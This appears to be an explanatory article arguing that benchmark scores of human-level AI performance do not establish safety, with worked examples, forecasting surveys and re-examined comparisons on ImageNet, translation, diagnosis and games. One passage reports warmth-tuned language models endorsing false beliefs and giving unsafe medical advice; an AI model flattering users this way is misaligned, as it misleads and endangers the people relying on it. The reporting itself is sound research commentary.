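# Neural networks and claims of human-level performance: why laboratory results may not carry over to safe use

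## What a claim of human-level performance says and what a claim of safety says

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote out. Neural networks label photographs, read medical scans, steer cars and run chatbots such as ChatGPT, and on many standard tests they now score as well as people or better. Developers and journalists call this human-level performance. Safety is an older idea, from the engineering of aircraft, reactors and medical devices, and it concerns how often a machine causes harm in use and how bad the harm is. A network that makes fewer mistakes than a person may well cause less harm, but it may also cause more, and we can't tell which from the test score alone.

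### How a network learns, and how developers test it

A neural network is made of artificial neurons, each of which is a short calculation. A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as the common one that replaces negative sums with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. When the input is a photograph, the first layer receives the brightness of the pixels and the last layer produces one number for each possible label. The label with the highest number is the network's answer. The largest networks have billions of weights or more, too many to set by hand.

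Training finds a network's weights. In supervised learning, developers gather examples labeled with the right answers, such as street scenes in which people have marked every pedestrian. The weights start at random values. A training program runs an example through the network, uses a formula (the loss function) to measure how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this for every example, often going through the whole collection many times. Language models start with a version of this that needs no human labels, because the right answer is the next word in the text. Game-playing programs and robot controllers often learn by reinforcement, in which good outcomes earn a reward and training makes the rewarded actions more likely.

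All these procedures reduce the average error on the training examples. None of them produces a definition of a pedestrian that an engineer could read and check, and none guarantees how the network will perform on other examples. So developers keep part of the data out of training, run the finished network on it and count the correct answers.

A benchmark is a public test, with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare systems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and described each as a task and a scoring rule that together stand in for some ability. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the rule is that the short final answer must exactly match the answer key.

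The items on a benchmark are a sample from a larger population of cases, called the test distribution. A score can describe performance on either the sample or the population. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of statistical guidance from the US standards institute, separates "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two language models can differ clearly on the fixed questions even when the evidence is too weak to conclude that they differ on the wider universe. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those on the test, and users may type many things that are not.

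Calling a score human-level also requires a human baseline, which is the score that a particular group of people got on the same benchmark under stated conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and giving them the same tasks, instructions, response format and tools as the machine. Many baselines are much rougher. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point to samples that are small or chosen for convenience, people and models answering different sets of items, and missing margins of error. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included any comparison to people.

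The meaning of "human-level" depends heavily on which people set the baseline. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, Romero and colleagues put experts in the relevant field at about 70% and the leading models of the time at 85 to 88%, so "human-level" there means better than specialists. On a benchmark whose baseline came from whoever was available online, it could mean something much weaker. In either case, it means only that a model matched or beat one baseline on one benchmark, which by itself doesn't show how well the model would do on other tasks.

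### The two claims side by side

A claim of human-level performance means that a network's average accuracy is at least as high as that of a given group of people on items from a given test distribution, under a given scoring rule.

A claim of safety is a claim that a whole system keeps the risk of harm below a level that society will tolerate when it is used in its operational domain, meaning the places and conditions for which its makers intend it. Risk here combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines it.

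Claims of human-level performance and claims of safety use different units. Accuracy is the share of items a system gets right, while safety calls for a rate of harmful failures per hour, mile or patient, together with some account of how bad those failures are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the average success rates usual in AI with aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

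The two claims also describe different things, because a benchmark score usually belongs to a model and people use systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. The surrounding parts can make a system much safer than the network inside it. Suppose a car's camera network labels ten frames a second and is right on 99.9% of them, so it mislabels 36 frames an hour. If the errors are scattered and the braking software waits for several frames to agree, hardly any of them will affect the car. If the errors come in runs, because the network mislabels an oddly painted lorry for three seconds, the car could crash even though its accuracy per frame is the same.

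### The steps from a test score to safety

Theorists of measurement disagree about what makes a test valid. Some treat validity as a property of the test itself. On the argument-based account, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets against that view, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, so one must first state the conclusion one wants to draw and then ask what would have to be true for the score to support it. When the conclusion is "this system is safe to use", at least five things have to be true:

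1. The test items represent the cases that arise in use.
2. The score counts the errors that matter, and counts them according to the harm they do.
3. The test covers rare cases well enough to show how the network handles them.
4. The rest of the system, and the people who use it, behave as the argument assumes.
5. Conditions in use stay as they were when the test took place.

Benchmarks often represent real-world tasks poorly. In the review by Bean and colleagues, fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their items solely from readily available data. If items come from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, for example, the numbers were chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to its work with awkward numbers. A test can also reward a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.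 Bengio and colleagues note that multiple-choice formats are prone to this and inflate scores as a result.

Scoring rules also cause problems. The most common rule, which 81.3% of the reviewed benchmarks used at least in part, requires an exact match with an answer key and treats all wrong answers alike. Rabanser and colleagues study agents, which are language models that act through software tools. For an agent, the same "fail" can mean a badly formatted reply or a deleted file. Sometimes the answer key itself is wrong. An earlier audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in one agent benchmark, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26.

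An average success rate also hides whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Two agents can each succeed 80% of the time, but one always fails on the same fifth of its tasks, while the other fails at random on any task one time in five. Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference by running each task several times, finding its success rate *p*, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. The predictable agent gets 1 and the random one gets 0.36. An operator can keep the predictable agent away from the tasks it fails, but must check every output of the random one. The researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Accuracy had risen much faster than reliability, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on other runs.

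Some harms do not appear in benchmark scores. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models received extra training to make them sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models.

### Rare cases: a worked example

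Suppose 99% of the cases a system handles are common and 1% are rare. A network is right on 98% of the common cases and 20% of the rare ones, while a person is right on 95% of both. The network's overall score is 0.99 × 98% + 0.01 × 20% = 97.2%, against 95% for the person, so by the usual definition it exceeds human-level performance.

Now let an error on a common case cost 1 unit of harm and an error on a rare case cost 100. The expected harm per case is:

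- Network: (0.99 × 0.02 × 1) + (0.01 × 0.80 × 100) = 0.02 + 0.80 = 0.82
- Person: (0.99 × 0.05 × 1) + (0.01 × 0.05 × 100) = 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10

The network causes about eight times as much harm as the person. Over 10,000 cases, it makes 278 errors and the person makes 500, but 80 of the network's errors are on rare cases, compared with 5 of the person's. A random test of 1,000 items would contain about ten rare cases. Failing eight of them lowers the network's score by less than one percentage point, which is easy to overlook in a published result.

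The figures are invented, and the result depends on them. The network becomes more harmful than the person once a rare error does about four times as much harm as a common one. If a rare error does 100 times as much harm, the network would have to be right on about 92% of rare cases to match the person. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how one grades severity. Rabanser and colleagues grade agents' rule violations at 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high. That is only a fourfold range, and on that scale the network and the person here would come out almost level. A factor of 100 is a reasonable guess where most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, which is how *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the failures of agents. Rabanser and colleagues also report safety separately and leave it out of their overall reliability score, because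 an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1% would look fine in an average.

A network can also score lower than the person and still be safer. One that is right on 92% of common cases and 99% of rare ones scores 92.1%, below the person, but does slightly less harm (0.09 against 0.10), so a developer who chose by benchmark score alone would reject the safer of the two.

### Users, and conditions that change

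If a human reviewer catches nine in ten errors made by the first network in the example, whatever their kind, the network's expected harm drops from 0.82 to 0.08, which is below that of the person working alone. If the reviewer catches half, the harm is still 0.41. Rabanser and colleagues similarly point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. How many errors a reviewer catches depends on the reviewer, though, and no benchmark of the network measures it. People also show automation bias, a tendency to rely on an automated system without enough scrutiny, and they get little practice at spotting errors when a network is right 97% of the time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* therefore advises against treating a reported incident rate as a property of the model alone.

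Even a system that has passed every other step can fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which developers trained or tested a network and the cases it handles in use. The difference may exist on the first day, as when a hospital's scanner differs from the one that produced the training images, or it may appear later, as when a company moves its database and the fields come back in a new order.

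Shift can occur without anything new appearing. If the rare cases in the example grow from 1% to 5% of the total, and the network and the person are exactly as skilled as before, the network's score falls to 94.1%, just below the person's 95%, while its expected harm rises almost fivefold, to 4.02. The person's expected harm rises to 0.30.

These problems vary with what a network produces. An image classifier returns one label from a fixed list, which a tester can mark right or wrong. A language model returns an open-ended answer, which may be partly right, or wrong in a way the scoring rule does not cover. A network that controls a car or a robot produces a series of actions, and because each action changes the next input, a small early error can lead to situations that were not in the training data.

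## Forecasts and expert surveys, and how they turned out

A forecast about AI may concern what a network can do on a test or what people will use it for, and the two are easy to confuse. "AI will drive trucks by 2027" can mean that somebody could build a truck that drives itself well, or that haulage firms will own fleets of them. In recent years, forecasters have mostly expected networks to reach test results later than they did, while several of the best-known forecasts about use put it too early. There are exceptions to both patterns.

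### The large surveys

Polls on the timing of human-level machine intelligence go back to at least 1972, when Donald Michie questioned participants in a London lecture series. Most of them thought something like it was 50 or more years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Four decades later, the median expert polled in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gave it an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050. To qualify in that survey, a machine only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person.

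AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known series of surveys and uses a stricter definition of human-level performance. For the first round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked most respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked a smaller group about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

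Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. Newspapers report the year in which the average curve crosses 50%.

| Survey taken in | Responses | Response rate | Even chance of all tasks | Even chance of all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
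| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analyzed) | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The middle rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The last comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey round that AI Impacts published in September 2026. The date for all tasks hardly moved in the first six years. A separate 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), also put it at 2060. The date then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

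All these dates, including those for occupations, are forecasts of capability. The 2022 and 2023 questionnaires told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so an answer of 2047 is not a forecast of when a hospital or a bus company would adopt the technology.

### How the wording changes the answer

Jobs are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. The two dates in each row should therefore be close, but they are between 56 and 104 years apart. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. One difference is that people who got the occupation question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may have led them to give later dates.

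A smaller change, in how the question was asked, also had a large effect. In 2023 half the respondents gave the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach a given level, and the other half gave the chance for a given year. Answers to the first version implied an even chance in 17 years, and answers to the second implied an even chance in 34 years. Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The median respondent asked when the chance would reach 50% said in 20 years, while the median respondent asked for the chance within 20 years said 30%.

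He also pooled the task and occupation answers and took the median curve instead of the mean, which moved the even-chance date from 2047 to 2073. The spread of answers is probably the more useful part of his analysis. The middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%, too wide a range to give planners an expert view they could act on.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the question had instead asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert who was sure of moderate progress could still expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid".

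The choice of who responds to the AI Impacts surveys affects the results less than critics have supposed, at least on the traits measured. The invitation did not mention risk, the organizers paid respondents, and in 2023 they looked up the public records of several hundred people who had not replied. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts concludes that strong bias is unlikely. However, researchers in industry were underrepresented. In 2024 this probably included staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names and whose views may be quite different. Staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, see new models early and have a stake in them. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

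A survey can establish what a group of people believed on a certain date, which helps in checking claims that nobody in the field is worried, or that everybody is. It is weak evidence about the future, and AI Impacts itself calls the forecasts rough estimates. It is even weaker evidence about how often a particular system will injure someone, per mile or per patient, because the surveys' questions about harm concern humanity as a whole. In 2024, Portfolio reports, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

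### Tests passed early

One early forecast that proved too low was about CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories such as birds, cats and dogs. In 2011 the best program got about 80% right. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy sorted 400 of the images by hand, scored about 94%, and guessed that programs would find it hard to pass 80% and might eventually reach 85 to 90%. In 2015 he added a note to *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011) saying that this was "way off", because the best score was by then 95%, above his own.

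Researchers misjudged mathematics by much more. In 2016 they gave machines an even chance of routinely proving theorems fit for top journals by about 2059. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel some 20 years before it solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). Neither result quite meets the surveys' criteria, which required a machine either to routinely prove theorems of its own choosing or to solve a problem without further human input. Still, both came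 decades before respondents expected anything like them.

Benchmark scores rose just as abruptly. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version that month, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. In programming, the median expert in the LEAP survey forecast a top score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a model reached 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed.

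Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts of AI progress with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

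Forecasters have not always underestimated how fast AI capabilities would advance. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave an even chance that by early 2022 a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee, but those surveyed in 2023 still expected it to happen within the next ten years. Forecast dates had moved later for 15 of the 18 milestones that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016. The aggregate of the forecasts for 2025 collected by the website AI Digest was about right on benchmarks, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

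### Uses that came late

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years deep learning would read scans better than they did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction as missed, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists. This refutes his conclusion about training, but it doesn't show whether his forecast about capability was wrong. Radiologists also perform procedures and advise other doctors, and cheaper reading could lead doctors to order more scans. Only a trial that compares networks and radiologists on the same patients can settle which reads better.

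Both enthusiasts and skeptics misjudged when driverless cars would arrive. Elon Musk told investors in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but its first paid rides came in June 2025, with a small fleet in one city. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave an even chance that AI would outperform human truck drivers by 2027, and those surveyed in 2022 gave a later date. On the skeptical side, Granger wrote in *The encroachment of artificial intelligence*, an OECD chapter from the early 2020s, that every product still needed a human driver ready to take over, and that many experts thought products without one were a long way off. By November 2026, Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week with nobody at the wheel, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

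By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five famous predictions and counted one as correct, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses include the forecast about radiologists and one that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five cases chosen for their prominence prove little, and one of the misses, a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, may have been wrong mainly about timing. Infobae (October 2026) reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* that Claude had reached that share of the company's own code in September 2026, but Anthropic makes Claude and is probably more eager to use it than most firms are.

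The forecasters of 2025 also underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow, which is evidence against a general rule that use lags behind expectations. In the cases here, use lagged longest where a mistake can kill someone. Programmers started using AI sooner, and they can usually test its output before relying on it.

### What sets the pace of use

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. A hospital that buys a better network still has to decide who is responsible for the network's errors, reorganize its staff's work and satisfy a regulator, and a higher benchmark score does little to speed up these steps.

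In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that AI is hard to adopt but expects it to spread faster than personal computers did. He defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them, and AI has so far spread faster by measures such as company revenue. He also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could help organize its own adoption, though he allows that regulation might delay it.

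Another explanation is that the networks were never as good at the job as their scores implied. Granger observes that when employers test a human applicant, they leave out everything that all humans can do, such as avoiding bizarre and catastrophic mistakes. A network can pass the same test without having that ability. On this account, driverless cars came late because they could not yet drive well enough, and regulators and customers were right to be cautious. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would accept part of this, since they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

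Surveys show that people who expect very capable AI don't necessarily expect it to have large effects. A team led by the economist Ezra Karger gave the same scenarios to 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Even if AI progressed rapidly, only the specialists from the AI industry expected economic growth above 4% a year, according to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* By contrast, Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected more unemployment. Over half of Anthropic's staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, against 5% of US workers, but the link with expected unemployment was very similar in both groups, so they disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do.

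Alexander's argument is strongest when the obstacle is work that a better AI can do more of, such as writing software to connect a network to a hospital's records or retraining staff. It is weaker when the obstacle is missing evidence. A regulator that wants to know how patients fare five years after a network reads their scans has to wait five years, however capable the network is.

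## Tests that compare networks with people

To claim human-level performance, researchers need people to take the same test as the network, and often very few do. One trained annotator set the human baseline for the best-known image benchmark, and one games tester set it for the best-known collection of video games. Researchers have since repeated several well-known comparisons with other people, longer tasks or corrected answer keys. Some of the original claims were confirmed, while others were made several years before networks reached human level or were true of only part of the test.

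### Photographs

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs that was used in a yearly image recognition contest starting in 2010. In the contest's best-known form, entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and the organizers tested them on 100,000 others whose labels they kept secret. Each photograph has one official label, even if it shows several things, so the contest allowed five guesses per image. Programs were scored by top-5 error, the share of images whose official label was not among the five guesses.

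*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of how accurately people label photographs. A web page showed each test photograph beside a list of the categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. Untrained people found the labeling extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know which categories existed, so the researchers relied on two people who practiced first. One practiced on 500 images, then labeled 1,500 more at about one a minute, with a top-5 error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 contest, had an error of 6.8% on the same images. The other person practiced on only 100 images, then labeled 258, with an error of 12.0%, compared with GoogLeNet's 5.8% on those images.

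Karpathy's 5.1% error rate, which he reached after training, became the human baseline for ImageNet. He also put the labeling page online, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives the scores of five people who tried it without training and with no time limit. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. Measured against that median, networks reached human level in 2012, when the winning network's error was 15.3%. They didn't reach Karpathy's level until 2015.

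The trained annotator and GoogLeNet had similar scores but made different mistakes. Of the annotator's 76 errors, 28 were confusions between similar species or breeds (the contest had more than 120 kinds of dog), and another 18 occurred because he didn't realize the right category was on the list. Only 7 of GoogLeNet's 102 errors were confusions between similar species or breeds. It missed 22 objects because they were small or thin, such as an ant on a stem or a quill in somebody's hand, and 13 of the images it got wrong had a color filter. It also failed on 6 drawings, toys, statues and the like. The annotator made no errors because of small objects or artificial likenesses. Only 30 images were misclassified by both. Top-5 error counts all these mistakes the same, although in a street scene missing a small or thin object would matter far more than confusing two breeds of terrier.

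In February 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues reported an error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* and described it as the first published case of a program surpassing people on this contest. They got this figure by combining the outputs of six networks. Their best single network had an error of 5.71%, which is worse than the annotator's 5.1%. The 0.16-point gap between the combined networks and the annotator was also too small to show which was better, because the annotator's figure, based on 1,500 images, has a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way. This soon stopped mattering, because another network reached about 4.5% later that year. The researchers warned that their result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general. Their system made no errors in 113 categories, but it missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights.

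By then, ImageNet's labels had become a problem. Its creators had searched the web for each category name and asked crowd workers whether each picture showed an object from that category, without showing them the other categories. For *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had people re-examine 10,000 of the images. More than a fifth showed objects from several categories, and in nearly a third of those, the official label did not name what most people considered the main object. Networks still chose the official label far more often than chance would explain, so they were probably using shortcuts. For example, people wearing a pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet, are usually also in military uniform. Both are ImageNet categories, and a network can learn that the official label for such pictures is "pickelhaube".

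Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, checked all 676 apparent mistakes that one very accurate network made on 20,000 images. A panel of five decided that 298 of them (44%) were correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the official label. In one, the network had answered "bagel" for an unbaked bagel. In another, it had answered "taxi" for a plain yellow car. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and found that the network was right.

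The researchers then used the new labels to rescore two networks and the best human labeler from an earlier study, all on the same 1,000 images. Each gave one answer per image, which counted as right if it matched any valid label.

| | All categories | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B (network) | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups (network) | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
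| Best human labeler | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

Both networks beat the person overall because they did better on organisms. On objects the person was slightly ahead, but the 0.2-point lead over the better network amounts to two images at most. The networks' remaining errors are more relevant to safety. The panel called an error major if a person who knew the categories would find it obviously wrong, such as "jigsaw puzzle" for a piece of dough. About 41% of ViT-3B's errors were major, against 36% for Greedy Soups, a difference that could be due to chance. The better network made fewer mistakes, but they were not clearly milder.

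Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, have since relabeled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, the part that researchers use most. They judged about 12% of the official labels wrong and found no object from any category in 3.8% of the images. Russakovsky and colleagues had put the share of wrong labels at about 0.3%. The newer team also rewrote the category definitions and examined the images much more closely. They traced one snake photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah before changing its label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder".

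A score of 95% is possible even with so many wrong labels because five guesses often leave room for both the true label and the official one, and because networks trained on ImageNet seem to have learned its labeling patterns, including the errors. On the corrected labels, accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points for EVA-02, the most accurate network tested, but by 5.1 points for GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model. People are no longer a reliable standard for the labels either. When GPT-4o disagreed with the team's trained annotators on a set of difficult images, the annotators accepted the model's answer about half the time.

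### Translation

In March 2018 a team at Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of the human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The system's translations averaged 69.0, and those the team had commissioned from professionals averaged 68.5.

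A definition like this is weak because a small or careless study can easily miss a real difference. Translations that people had made by correcting Google Translate's output averaged 67.3, and the pooled data, with at least 1,827 ratings per system, were enough to distinguish them from the system's translations. This weakness was therefore probably not the main problem here. The choice of human translation made a bigger difference. The English version that came with the test set was also produced by people, but it averaged only 62.1. The team did not claim that parity would extend to other languages or kinds of text, or that the system's translations were free of errors.

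Two groups re-examined the claim within months. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators compare the same human and machine translations side by side and choose the better one, sometimes for a single sentence and sometimes for a whole article. On single sentences, the raters who judged meaning preferred the machine 103 times and the human 86 times, a difference that chance could explain. On whole articles, they preferred the human 104 times and the machine 74 times. Other raters saw only the English and judged how well it read. When they had a preference, they chose the human version 62% of the time for sentences and 69% of the time for articles.

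The system translated each sentence separately, so it couldn't carry information from one sentence to the next. In a six-sentence story about an app, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the system gave it three different names, one of which began with "Twitter". Someone who reads one sentence at a time can't notice this inconsistency. But the re-test was small, with about four raters for each question, and they often disagreed. The researchers also assumed from the start that the professionals were better and designed the test to show it.

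Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found another flaw. Some of the Chinese articles in the test set were translations. When the researchers used only text originally written in Chinese, they found evidence against parity. They also found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did and were better at telling human translations from machine ones. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) drew on such findings to recommend hiring professional raters, showing them whole documents, and using original source texts.

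Translation systems have since improved and now compare more favorably with human translators. At WMT, the yearly conference on machine translation, annotators mark the errors in each system's output and in a human translation, which is ranked alongside the systems. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that the human translation ranked first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 it ranked first for none of three, placing between second and ninth. The evidence for parity on these tests is much better than it was in 2018, but the human translations that the organizers obtained were often poor. Annotators found errors in 19% to 87% of their segments, depending on the language pair, so a careful professional might still beat the machines.

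Many developers use a program instead of human raters to compare a system's output with a human translation. Kim and colleagues tested some of these programs by corrupting the human translation, for example by writing Pablo Picasso where the source named another painter. No program caught the changed names reliably, and the changes reversed up to 8 of the 36 pairwise rankings among nine translation systems. A changed name could be a serious error in a court record or a prescription, even though it counts as a small one in scoring.

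### Diagnosis

In April 2026 the journal *Science* published a comparison based on 76 real patients from an emergency department. The researchers gave the same written records from several points in each patient's stay to two experienced doctors and to o1-preview, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, and asked for the most likely diagnoses. At triage, when the record is shortest, the model gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it for 67% of the patients, compared with 55% and 50% for the two doctors.

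Real patient records are better test items than exam questions because they are full of gaps and irrelevant detail. However, the test used few of them. The percentages correspond to about 51 patients for the model and 42 and 38 for the doctors, and two doctors are too few to show how doctors in general would do. The doctors also weren't doing their usual job, since they read about patients they could not see, question or examine. Triage staff mainly have to decide which patients can't wait. A system could name more diagnoses correctly than a doctor and still be worse at that decision if the ones it missed were heart attacks.

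Microsoft researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises with simulated patients. Each exercise begins with a short description of the patient. The doctor or program then asks questions and orders tests, each with a price, and a separate language model answers from the case file. In results that Microsoft released in 2025, its system, MAI-DxO, reached the right diagnosis in up to 85.5% of cases, while 21 practicing doctors averaged about 20%.

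The gap is too wide to be due to chance, but the conditions favored the machine. The doctors were not allowed to look anything up or ask a colleague, which a general practitioner with a baffling patient would normally do. The journal also picks its cases because they are puzzling. Every patient in them is ill, so a test like this can't measure how often the system would send a healthy person for a biopsy, one of the main ways a diagnostic system can do harm.

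### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, compares AI agents' work with work that freelance professionals delivered to paying clients. The projects come from fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Agents receive the same instructions and files as the professionals, and succeed on a project if human judges consider their work at least as good. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% in November 2026, and two other leading models succeeded on about 21% each.

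This is among the most convincing comparisons in the field, because the tasks are complete projects that somebody wanted done. A score of 41.3% means that on about two projects in five, a client would have been as well off with the agent as with the professional. The agent fell short of human-level performance on the whole set, because its work was worse than the professional's on most projects. The comparison is limited as evidence about safety because a client can reject this kind of work, such as a bad floor plan. The index therefore measures usefulness when someone inspects the result before relying on it, but not how much damage the failed work would have done if nobody had checked it.

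### Video games and drone races

The best-known early comparison on control tasks used Atari 2600 games. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) trained networks of the same design on 49 games, using only the screen image and the score. The human baseline was one professional games tester, who practiced each game for about two hours and played without sound. The networks had the equivalent of about 38 days of play per game.

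Because the games use different scoring systems, the researchers rescaled the results:

normalized score = 100 × (network − random play) / (tester − random play)

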